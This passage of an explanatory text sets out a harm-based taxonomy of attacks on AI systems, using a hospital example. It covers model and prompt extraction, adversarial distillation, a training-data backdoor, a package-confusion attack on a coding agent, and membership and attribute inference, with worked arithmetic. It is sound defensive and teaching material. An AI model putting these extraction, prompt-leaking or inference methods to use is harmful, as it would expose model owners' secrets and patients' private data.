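| The working assistant | Intellectual property: a company trains an imitation on its answers | Integrity: faint noise on a scan changes the reading | Availability: costly queries make the assistant too slow |

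Only one of the 24 cells is empty, but the hospital would not take them all equally seriously. It might not care who reads the prompt, and it could probably go a week without retraining the classifier.

If the library fails, the chatbot might stop answering, or it might keep answering from what the language model learned in training, with no guideline to support the answer. OWASP notes that attackers can trigger such failures to get around the system's normal checks. If the chatbot is designed to keep answering, an availability failure would also cause an integrity failure, so the hospital should record both in the library's availability cell.

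The rule distinguishes between victims only in the disclosure column. One justification is that disclosure is much harder to undo. The hospital can replace a changed file or restart a server, and it would do so in the same way whoever was harmed. But it cannot make a stranger forget a diagnosis. It can only deal with the consequences, which depend on whose secret was disclosed. The hospital would refer a stolen classifier to its lawyers, but it would need to tell patients if their diagnoses were exposed.

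ENISA's catalogue of 74 threats doesn't separate intellectual property from privacy. One entry covers both getting a model's parameter values and finding out whether some data was in the training set. ENISA marks this entry as a threat to confidentiality and availability, so a reader can't tell from the labels that the two attacks have quite different victims.

The rule also differs from FIPS 199, which counts the destruction of information as a loss of integrity. Deleting the classifier's weights makes them unusable, so the grid lists it under availability, as do Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues.

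### The four definitions

| Category | Definition | Includes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | An attack on intellectual property gives somebody unauthorised access to, or use of, a model or other confidential material belonging to an organisation. | Copying weights, training an imitation on a model's answers, extracting a secret prompt or a company's own data | Downloading a model that its owner has published; a developer training on other people's copyrighted work |
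| Privacy | An attack on privacy reveals something about an identifiable person to somebody who has no right to know it. | Recovering training records, finding out that a person was in them, reading users' questions | Exposing company secrets; altering or deleting a personal record |
| Integrity | An attack on integrity makes a system behave in a way that its operator did not intend. | Poisoning training data, changing weights, planting documents, altering an input to fool the model | Honest mistakes; making the system too slow or too unreliable to use |
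| Availability | An attack on availability keeps people from getting a usable service when they need it. | Sending costly inputs, deleting files, degrading answers until people give up on the system | Accidental power cuts; wrong answers in selected cases |

The copyright exclusion may surprise readers, since *AI Security Map* lists copyright infringement among the effects of AI on people. A novelist whose book a developer used without permission may well have a grievance against the developer, but that use is not an attack on the AI system.

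The definition of privacy is narrower than ENISA's personal data protection. If somebody alters a patient's record and the classifier misreads her scans as a result, the attack falls under integrity in the grid. The hospital's data protection officer may still have to handle it, and can find it by searching the "who suffers" column for patients.

Attacks that make a system's answers worse in general are hard to classify as integrity or availability attacks, so the definitions separate the two by whether people can still use the service. Misuse of a chatbot also fits the definition of an integrity attack, although it may harm no asset on the list.

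### Comparison with OWASP's six impacts

OWASP arrives at a similar scheme with six impacts, which it groups under three attacker goals: disclose, deceive and disrupt.

| OWASP's impact | Goal | Category under the collapsing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality of training or test data | Disclose | Privacy or intellectual property, depending on the data |
| Loss of confidentiality of the model, or of the process and data behind it | Disclose | Usually intellectual property |
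| Loss of confidentiality of inputs, or of text that the system adds to them | Disclose | Privacy or intellectual property, depending on the text |
| Loss of integrity of the model's behaviour | Deceive | Integrity |
| Loss of availability of the model | Disrupt | Availability |
| Harm to assets that are not specific to AI | Disrupt or disclose | Any of the four, but the asset belongs on another list |

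OWASP classifies disclosure by what information gets out, rather than by whose secret it was, as the four-category scheme does. OWASP's version is easier for engineers, who know where the training data is and can protect it without deciding whether it counts as personal. It also draws attention to the confidentiality of inputs. A hospital that thinks of privacy only in terms of training records could easily forget that doctors also type patients' details into the chatbot.

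One OWASP heading can cover very different losses, since the training data might be patients' scans or a company's weather measurements. OWASP's heading for the model also includes the data that led to it, so valuable training data could go under either of two headings.

OWASP simplifies alteration in the same way as the collapsing rule. It gives changes to training data, weights or retrieved documents no separate impacts, and counts them all as harm to the model's behaviour.

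The sixth impact covers assets such as the hospital's payroll database, which an attacker might reach after breaking in through the assistant. OWASP regards AI security as an extension of an organisation's existing security programme, which should already cover such a database. It seems right for the four-category scheme to leave the database to that programme too, because otherwise the list of AI assets would include everything on the hospital's network.

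### Using the grid to check for particular attacks

The grid can also help with *threat modelling*, which means working out which attacks could succeed against a particular system. In a framework such as ATLAS, the defender starts with an attack and checks whether each step would work on the product. In the method of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, the defender instead starts with the product, going through each stage of building and running it and noting what an attacker could do to each asset. Separately, the defender lists the minimum an attacker must be able to do, and to which assets, for each known attack. If the notes cover everything an attack requires, the system is at risk from that attack.

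The main example is a backdoor in a filter that blocks offensive advertisements. The attacker adds images with a hidden pattern to the filter's training data, labelled as harmless, and later puts the same pattern on an offensive advertisement to get it through. The attacker must be able both to add to the training data and to make limited changes to the filter's inputs once it is in use. An attacker who poisons the data but cannot afford advertising space, for example, cannot use the backdoor.

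For the hospital, the relevant cells are the alteration of training records and the alteration of new scans. Suppose a partner clinic supplies some of the training scans and also sends in new ones for the classifier to read. Someone at the clinic could then alter both, which makes the backdoor a realistic threat. If the hospital trains only on its own scans, the clinic can no longer alter the training records, and the hospital can rule it out as a source of this attack.

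This method lets the hospital reuse its notes. When researchers publish a new attack, somebody has to work out its requirements only once, and every hospital that has completed its notes can then compare them with those requirements. People who are not AI specialists can also contribute. A hardware engineer may know that a certain fault lets an attacker briefly change a model's weights, without knowing which AI attacks that would make possible.

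Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also apply the method to an AI *agent*, a system that takes actions as well as giving answers. Their agent writes, compiles and debugs programs in the Rust programming language. One attack they describe exploits the way the agent fetches packages, which are ready-made pieces of code. The attacker publishes a malicious package on a public site under the same name as one of a company's private packages, and words a request so that the agent asks for the package without specifying the private source. The agent's build tool downloads the malicious version, which runs with the same privileges as the company's own code.

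Analysing the agent required listing assets that a plain chatbot doesn't have, including the user's project files and the agent's login details for private package stores. If the hospital let its chatbot book appointments, the appointment diary would likewise become an asset, with a privacy cell for who is seeing which specialist, an integrity cell for false bookings and an availability cell for a diary that nobody can open.

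Assets and attack surfaces are hard to keep apart, even with a method built around assets. The "asset" column in the table of the Rust agent's vulnerabilities includes the interface for running commands and the protocol that connects the agent to a debugger. These are attack surfaces, which an attacker would use to reach and harm the code, data and login details beyond them.

### When the hospital rents its models

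OWASP distinguishes between using a model that a supplier runs, running somebody else's model, and training or adapting one. It advises recording the responsibilities for each component, because one product often combines all three approaches. The hospital combines two of them, as it trained the classifier and runs a published language model.

Suppose the hospital now rents both models from suppliers that run them on their own servers. Its list changes as follows:

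| Asset | What changes for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Training records | The row disappears, unless a supplier adapts the model to the hospital's records |
| Weights of both models | Disclosure becomes the suppliers' loss; the hospital still suffers if somebody alters the weights or the models go down |
| New scans, staff questions and answers | The privacy cells become more serious, because the data now leaves the hospital |
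| Guideline library, index and prompt | The hospital remains responsible for them, but the prompt and the retrieved passages now go to a supplier with each question |
| The working assistant | It stops whenever a supplier's service or the internet connection fails |
| Paid-for usage (new) | A flood of queries can run up the bill or use up the hospital's allowance, even if the suppliers' servers cope easily |

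Renting moves most of the intellectual property risk to the suppliers, leaving the hospital to protect only its own guidelines and prompt. The risk to this hospital's past patients also falls, since a rented classifier was presumably trained on other patients' data. But the risk to current patients rises, because the supplier's model must process each scan in readable form outside the hospital. OWASP suggests asking where the model actually runs, what the supplier logs and how long it keeps the logs. The answers can change. For example, OWASP mentions that a US court required OpenAI to retain logs for a time because of litigation. OWASP also calls for a fair comparison, since a supplier may protect the data better than the hospital could.

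The hospital cannot inspect the suppliers' systems, so it cannot check whether weights were altered before filling in those cells. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend writing down assumptions instead, in the same form as the hospital's own findings and with a reason for each. Reasons might include records of where the model came from, the producer's reputation, or wide use and study of the model. For example, the hospital might assume that an outsider could have added some data to the classifier's training set but could not have changed its weights directly. If the hospital then learns of a break-in at the supplier that proves the assumption wrong, it knows which cell to revise.

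## Attacks on intellectual property: copying or stealing a model

When somebody steals a model, the owner still has it. The X-ray company can keep selling readings from its model after a rival copies the weights, but it loses exclusive control of the model and the head start it paid for. Because no file goes missing, the company may not notice the theft for months. Getting the copy back would not undo the theft, since the rival can keep a duplicate.

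"The model" covers several things that an attacker can take separately:

| What the attacker takes | What it is | How an outsider can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The weights | Solve for them from the model's confidence scores |
| Architecture | The number, size and type of the layers | Query the model, or measure the hardware while it runs |
| Hyperparameters | Settings that engineers choose for training | Query the model for signs of how they trained it |
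| Behaviour | The answers the model gives | Collect answers and train an imitation |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions to a language model | Ask the model to repeat them |

A thief who takes a model's files from an engineer's computer or a live server gets the weights and usually the architecture at once. With only query access, an attacker has to infer these, and often recovers only fragments of a large model. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers queried commercial language models and worked out one complete layer of weights and the width of the internal layers, which the developers had kept secret.

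Papers draw the lines between these items differently. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) treats stealing the architecture and stealing the hyperparameters as separate attacks, but *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) counts one feature of the architecture, whether a network contains convolutions (layers that scan an image patch by patch), among the hyperparameters. This hardly matters for a taxonomy of harm, because both attacks harm the same owner and can share a row.

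A good system prompt may draw on a lot of specialist knowledge, and Vassilev and colleagues note that companies can regard their prompts as "commercial secrets". They cite a study in which a small, fixed set of requests, such as asking the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and data. A common defence checks each answer for words that overlap with the prompt. An attacker could presumably get round this by asking for a translation, and Vassilev and colleagues consider such defences unproven.

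The same requests can extract documents that the software has added to the model's input, such as a company's price list (intellectual property) or a patient's notes (privacy).

### Working out the weights from the answers

The textbook case of model extraction is an attack on *logistic regression*, a simple and very common model for yes-or-no predictions. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that an attacker can recover a logistic regression with *d* inputs from *d* + 1 answers.

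Suppose a software company sells clinics a model that predicts whether a patient will miss an appointment. It has two inputs: x₁ is 1 if the patient has missed an appointment before, and x₂ is 1 if the clinic has sent a reminder. Otherwise each is 0. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, the *bias* b, to get a score:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

It then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

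p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The company tells its customers p and keeps w₁, w₂ and b secret. But anyone who knows p can reverse the last step, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives the customer one linear equation in the three unknowns, and three queries are enough to solve for them:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | Score z | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 | b = −1 |
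| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2 | w₂ = −1 |

The customer now has a copy of the whole model and can test it on a patient who has missed an appointment before and has had a reminder. The copy gives a score of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. If the company's service gives the same probability, the copy is right, and the customer never has to pay for another prediction.

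A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one bias, so the attacker needs *d* + 1 equations, and each query has to add new information. Sending (1, 0) twice, for example, would reveal nothing about w₂. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so the customer needs only three answers even if the company needed ten million appointments to learn its three numbers.

Tramèr and colleagues tried the attack on logistic regressions they had trained on public data sets. Every copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. They also attacked the live services of Amazon and BigML, where models in their own accounts stood in for a victim's. Copying one of the Amazon models took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

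Bigger models take more work to copy. The equations for a small neural network with 2,225 parameters can't be solved directly, so Tramèr and colleagues used a program to search for weights that fitted the model's answers. The copy agreed with the original on about 98% of test inputs after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

The attack relies on detailed answers. If the software company rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, the customer would see 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, and the same arithmetic would give a bias of −0.85 and weights of 1.69 and −1.35. The copy would then give the patient with the reminder a probability of 38% instead of 50%. Rounding would also make the answers less precise for honest customers.

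Withholding the probabilities slows an attacker down but may not stop the attack. Using only the yes-or-no labels, Tramèr and colleagues still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, although they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Accurate copies and faithful copies

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conflicting goals for a copy, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy means giving correct answers, and fidelity means giving the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones.

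Suppose the X-ray model tends to misread scans of patients with pacemakers. A rival who wants to sell a competing service would prefer a copy that reads those scans correctly, but a fraudster who wants to use a copy to prepare altered scans needs it to make the same mistakes as the original. Jagielski and colleagues call the rival's motive theft and the fraudster's reconnaissance, meaning preparation for another attack. Only theft is mainly an attack on intellectual property, though both attackers break the model's confidentiality.

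An attacker who already has unlabelled data can make an accurate copy of a model with surprisingly few queries. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker about 73,000 unlabelled photographs of house numbers and let it query the victim model for labels on only 250 of them. The copy classified 95.8% of new photographs correctly, compared with 97.4% for the original. The X-ray rival may be in a similar position, with plenty of scans but too few doctors to label them.

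Fidelity is much harder, and for many networks it is impossible to recover an exact copy of the weights through queries. One example is a network made of *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If a unit has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, changing them to 6 and 1 leaves the network's answer to every input the same, so an attacker can't tell the two versions apart by querying them. An owner who suspects a rival of copying its model through queries therefore shouldn't expect to find its own weights in the rival's file, and will have to prove the copying some other way.

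The best copy an attacker can hope for is *functionally equivalent*, meaning it gives the same answer as the original to every input. Jagielski and colleagues proved that making one can take an infeasible number of queries in the worst case. Somebody could design a network that outputs zero for almost every input, and the attacker would have to search for the exceptions. If the inputs are 8-bit pixels, adding three units to the width of such a network multiplies the number of queries needed by 256.

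They also proved that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with access to the weights of both. (No known method for solving NP-hard problems stays fast as the problems grow.) Vassilev and colleagues misreport this slightly by describing extraction itself as NP-hard. The obstacle to extraction is the number of queries it requires.

Training an imitation falls well short of equivalence, even under ideal conditions. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the exact training method and random starting point of a model that sorts pictures of clothes. The copies agreed with the original on at most 93.7% of test pictures, because of tiny variations in graphics processors' arithmetic, and on at most 73.6% of pictures altered to fool the original.

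Solving for the weights directly works far better on small networks. Along a straight line through the possible inputs, the output of a ReLU network is a series of straight segments that bends wherever a unit switches on or off. Jagielski and colleagues found the bends, measured how much the slope changed at each, and used the changes to calculate the weights feeding that unit. They then solved for the second layer by ordinary algebra. For networks with up to 100,000 parameters, the copies agreed with the originals on at least 99.98% of test images, and the attack took about 12 queries per parameter.

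The method works only on two-layer networks and needs the model's raw scores to many decimal places. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that every defence they list for limiting what each answer reveals would stop it from working. Those defences are less effective against an imitator who sends the model ordinary pictures and learns from its answers. This kind of copying became the subject of a political dispute in 2026.

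### The 2026 dispute over distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes *adversarial* when someone does it to another company's model against that company's terms.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on an industrial scale (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

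| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, the laboratories went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. Each request looked harmless by itself, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at the same narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly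 half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The laboratories were trying to copy Claude's behaviour and could not have been recovering its weights. Even if the method for two-layer networks worked on a language model, 16 million queries would be enough to recover only about 1.3 million parameters, and commercial language models are far larger. The campaigns were what Jagielski and colleagues call accuracy extraction, because the laboratories wanted models that were good at coding and didn't care whether those models shared Claude's mistakes.

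Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory. It named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

Some details in that advisory are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and both American models came out after the middle of that year. Perhaps the agencies had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. Their list for Moonshot AI also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, so training on its outputs is hard to describe as stealing.

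The US government began to respond on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities of using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts "to expose proprietary information", in a passage quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with US companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, The Next Web reported. It is a policy statement and imposes no penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, called for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

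A bill in Congress, H.R. 8283 (the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act), would require the government to assess model extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Two members of the House introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill was still not law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it.

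In October, Johnson (2026) reported on a later bipartisan bill that would have NIST write guidance on countering distillation attacks. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models that recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

The accused companies have offered little public defence. None of the three that Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Martindale (2026) reported in September, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, that China's government had answered the American measures by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

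### How far the law treats a model's behaviour as property

Anthropic accused the laboratories of violating its terms of service and regional access restrictions, but did not allege copyright or patent infringement. As Fortune (2026) observed, the accusation left open where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

Copyright and trade secret law do not fit distillation neatly. Copyright protects a particular piece of text or code, but a rival can learn a skill from a text without reproducing it. US copyright also generally requires a human author, so it may not cover Claude's answers. Trade secret law suits a stolen file of weights much better than it suits answers sold to the public. The main US statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, expressly allows reverse engineering, which is roughly what a customer does by studying a product's answers. But the Act also forbids obtaining secrets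 by misrepresentation, and opening thousands of accounts under false names looks much like misrepresentation.

*美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), points out that under trade secret law an owner would struggle to prove that particular outputs gave a competitor's model a particular ability. US prosecutors could try the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they would have trouble reaching people overseas.

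H.R. 8283 would get around some of these problems by creating a new legal wrong. 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, for a Taiwanese news service, that critics think the bill's definition relies too heavily on whether somebody broke a company's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could alter the reach of federal sanctions by editing its terms. The critics would prefer a definition that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. They also want stronger evidence before the government puts anybody on a public list, and protection for open-source development and safety research.

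The name "intellectual property" therefore probably claims more than the law gives. A designer could switch to "model confidentiality", as OWASP does, but that fits distillation poorly too, because the answers themselves are no secret. It seems better to keep the familiar name, to make the owner's permission the test, and to record the legal basis in a separate note. Permission gives a usable answer in most cases:

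| Case | Attack on intellectual property? | Legal position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody copies the weights from a company's server | Yes | Computer fraud and trade secret law both apply |
| A rival trains on a model's answers, using false accounts and against the terms | Yes | Breach of contract; the rest is unsettled |
| A rival buys records of other customers' conversations and trains on them | Only if the seller had no right to pass them on | Depends on the seller's contract |
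| A developer trains on the answers of a model whose owner allows it | No | Lawful |
| A company distils its own model | No | Lawful |

Buying conversations may become the most important of these cases. Martindale describes it as harder to stop than direct querying because the buyer sends the model no requests and so leaves no pattern for the owner to detect.

### Why NIST files model extraction under privacy

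The NIST taxonomy classifies model extraction as a privacy attack because machine learning researchers customarily use "privacy" for confidential information about models as well as people. In it, Vassilev and colleagues define a privacy compromise as the unintended leakage of "restricted or proprietary information", which can be training data, weights or architecture.

Grouping model theft with privacy attacks makes sense from the attacker's side, because someone probing for information about the training data and a rival copying the model both send queries to infer something the company has hidden. The grouping makes less sense when judged by who is harmed, and Vassilev and colleagues address this in a footnote. They define a privacy violation as "a loss of confidential information about an ML model", so even a model trained only on weather measurements can be the target of one. If the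 leak goes on to harm individuals, for example through identity theft, it may also count as a privacy event in the ordinary sense.

The same label covers prompt extraction, even though Vassilev and colleagues call prompts commercial secrets when they discuss that attack. Their index also lists model extraction only for predictive systems, although the diagram and the text cover it for generative systems too. Anyone using the index as a checklist for a chatbot would miss the kind of attack Anthropic reported.

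Grouping the two kinds of secret can also mislead people about defences. *Differential privacy*, which adds carefully measured noise during training, limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record. Vassilev and colleagues recommend it against attacks that reconstruct records or reveal who was in the data, but note that it offers no guarantee against model extraction. If the X-ray company trained its model this way, its patients' records would be safer, but its rival could copy the model as easily as before.

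The NIST scheme is easy to convert to the four categories because Vassilev and colleagues divide privacy attacks into *model privacy* and *data privacy*. Model privacy attacks go under intellectual property, and the collapsing rule classifies data privacy attacks by whose secret they expose.

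## Attacks on privacy: recovering personal data from a model

Moving model theft to intellectual property leaves only attacks on data in NIST's privacy category, and these vary a lot in how much they reveal. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) ranks membership inference as the mildest, attribute inference as intermediate, and reconstruction of the original data as complete leakage. The table adds property inference at the mild end and splits reconstruction into two attacks that people often confuse.

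| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns | Asset harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property inference | The model, or an account to query it | A fact about the whole training set | The training data as a whole |
| Membership inference | One person's complete record | Whether that record was in the training set | That training record |
| Attribute inference | Part of one person's record | A missing detail, such as a gene variant | That training record |
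| Model inversion | The name of a class, such as "pneumonia" | What a typical member of the class looks like | The records in that class |
| Training data extraction | Some text to start the model off | Passages of the training data, word for word | The records in those passages |

### Property inference

Suppose a chain of shops trains a model on its sales records to forecast demand, and lets its suppliers query the model. A competitor wants to know how much the chain depends on discounts. The competitor makes up several sets of sales data, some with 20% of sales at a discount and some with 60%, and trains a model on each. It finds queries that the two groups of models answer differently, sends them to the chain's model, and checks which group's answers are closer to the ones it gets back.

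Vassilev and colleagues describe versions of this attack that need access to the full model and others that need only its predicted labels. An attacker who can also add records to the training data can make the differences easier to detect.

The competitor learns a business secret but nothing new about any shopper. NIST files property inference under privacy, but under the four definitions this is an attack on intellectual property, because the discount figures are a company's confidential information. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives an example even further from anyone's private life. A classifier trained on bitcoin logs can reveal whether the machines that produced the logs had been patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two well-known processor flaws.

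Property inference is harder to classify when the training data comes from a hospital. If an outsider works out that 8% of the X-ray model's training scans show tuberculosis, they have learned a fact about the hospital, not about a patient. But if they work out that every scan from one small clinic shows tuberculosis, anybody who learns this and knows that a neighbour was scanned there for the project also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. It seems best to record property inference under intellectual property by default, and to add privacy when the fact, combined with what people already know, reveals something about a particular person.

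### Membership inference

The investigator with the old X-ray has a complete record and an account with the company. She wants to know whether the scan was in the training set.

The simplest test uses the model's *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model is on one example. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. If it gives 0.60, the loss is 0.51. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training examples, so a low loss is some evidence that an example was among them. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned this into an attack that guesses a record was in the training data when the model's error on it is more typical of training data than of new data. In practice, the attacker often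 picks a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples, and flags every record whose loss is below it.

Suppose the investigator tries the test on 100 scans that were in the training set and 100 that were not. It flags 70 of the members and 40 of the non-members. Yeom and colleagues measure success by the *advantage*, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

advantage = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

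An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and a perfect attacker has an advantage of 1. The same test gives the right answer for 130 of the 200 scans, or 65%.

The attack works better on a model that *overfits*, meaning that it performs much better on its training examples than on new ones. If the X-ray model reads 95% of its training scans correctly but only 80% of new scans, an attacker can guess "member" whenever the model is right and get an advantage of 0.15. A developer can therefore get a rough idea of the risk from these two accuracy figures. A small gap doesn't prove that a model is safe, though, because Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training method that produces a model with normal accuracy on new data but reveals the training set to anyone who knows how to query it.

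### Why a few confident answers matter more than the average

Half of the investigator's 200 scans were in the training set, which made her task much easier than it would be in practice. Suppose an insurer tests 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training set. The insurer can use the loss test or a much stricter test that flags only 5% of members but almost no one else.

| | Loss test | Cautious test |
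|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 700 (70%) | 50 (5%) |
| Non-members flagged | 3,600 (40%) | 9 (0.1%) |
| Advantage | 0.30 | 0.049 |
| Flagged people who really were members | 16% | 85% |

The cautious test has about a sixth of the loss test's advantage, but it should worry the patients more because the insurer can act on the 59 names it flags. The loss test flags 4,300 names, most of them wrong.

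Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show that average accuracy can hide a privacy risk. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Their average accuracy is identical, but A exposes real people and B is useless. They therefore recommend reporting how many members of the training set an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

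The loss test does badly by that standard. On a standard image classifier it was right 60% of the time on average, yet at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members at all. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. Some images are just easy, and a model does well on them whether or not it has seen them before. (The test was excellent at the opposite job. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members.)

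Carlini and colleagues designed the *likelihood ratio attack*, or LiRA, to account for some examples being harder for a model than others. The attacker trains many *shadow models*, which imitate the target, some with the record in their training data and some without it. The attacker then checks which group's losses on that record better match the target's loss. At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified about ten times as many training records as earlier attacks.

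Researchers still disagree about how dangerous LiRA is in practice. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker 256 shadow models but made three other conditions more realistic. The developer used standard techniques against overfitting, the attacker had to choose a threshold without seeing the target's own training data, and members made up at most 10% of the candidates. The share of flagged records that really were members often fell from nearly 100% to far less. The records that LiRA flagged with the most confidence also varied considerably between training runs.

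Their data consisted of small photographs, traffic signs and shopping records. The risk may be worse for medical data. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured the risk to each patient. They used seven large clinical data sets, according to Nature Asia. Attacks on some patients succeeded almost every time, even where the success rate across all patients was close to guessing. Patients from under-represented groups were more exposed, whether the researchers grouped people by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or type of scan. Larger models also left more patients exposed. The researchers want developers to check the risk to each patient before releasing a model, according to a 2026 press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM).

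These findings are compatible. Jebreel and colleagues show that an attacker who searches through a large population will often be wrong, while Knolle and colleagues show that good average privacy can hide a patient about whom the attacker will nearly always be right. A hospital therefore needs to worry about its most exposed patients even when the average is good.

For language models, the largest test so far is Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA properly. They scored the attack by *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. Under normal training conditions LiRA beat guessing, but its AUC always stayed below 0.7. When they trained a model twice on half the data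 instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

### What membership gives away

Learning that somebody was in a training set can reveal a lot about them or almost nothing. If the data comes from a study of people with a rare disease, membership reveals that the person has the disease, whereas membership in a general hospital's data shows only that the person was a patient there.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the attacker must already know a good deal about the person. The paper tested models trained on health records and found no clear separation between patients whose records were in the training data and those whose records were not, even when the test used a long stretch of a patient's history. It considers an attack that works with only a few facts much more worrying.

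*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that membership can reveal an attribute for certain only when membership itself is no secret. Suppose an attacker knows that Jane is 54 and lives in a certain town. The attacker makes up two records for her, one with diabetes and one without, and the membership test picks out the one with diabetes. If the training set covers only part of the town, the matching record could belong to another woman of 54, so Jane can plausibly deny that it is hers. If the set covers the whole town, everybody already knows that Jane is in it.

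This argument is good for tables with a few columns but weaker for X-rays, since another patient is very unlikely to have the same scan. It also doesn't help when everyone in the training set has the same disease, because membership alone then reveals the disease. So membership inference belongs under privacy, but a risk register should note what membership would reveal in each data set.

### Attribute inference

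An attribute inference attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to fill in the rest. Yeom and colleagues analyse an attack by Fredrikson and colleagues, who tried to infer patients' genotypes from partial medical records and a model trained on similar records.

Suppose a hospital's model recommends the dose of a drug from a patient's age, weight and whether the patient carries a certain gene variant. An attacker knows a patient's age and weight, and also knows that the patient takes 5 mg a day. About 10% of people carry the variant. The attacker asks the model for a dose twice, once for a carrier and once for a non-carrier. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mg, the attacker can score each guess by e^(−error²/2) and multiply by how common it is:

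| Guess | Model's dose | Error | Score for the error | Share of people | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 5.1 mg | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.0995 |
| Non-carrier | 7.8 mg | 2.8 | 0.020 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The queries raised the chance that the patient was a carrier from 10% to about 85% (0.0995 out of a total of 0.1175).

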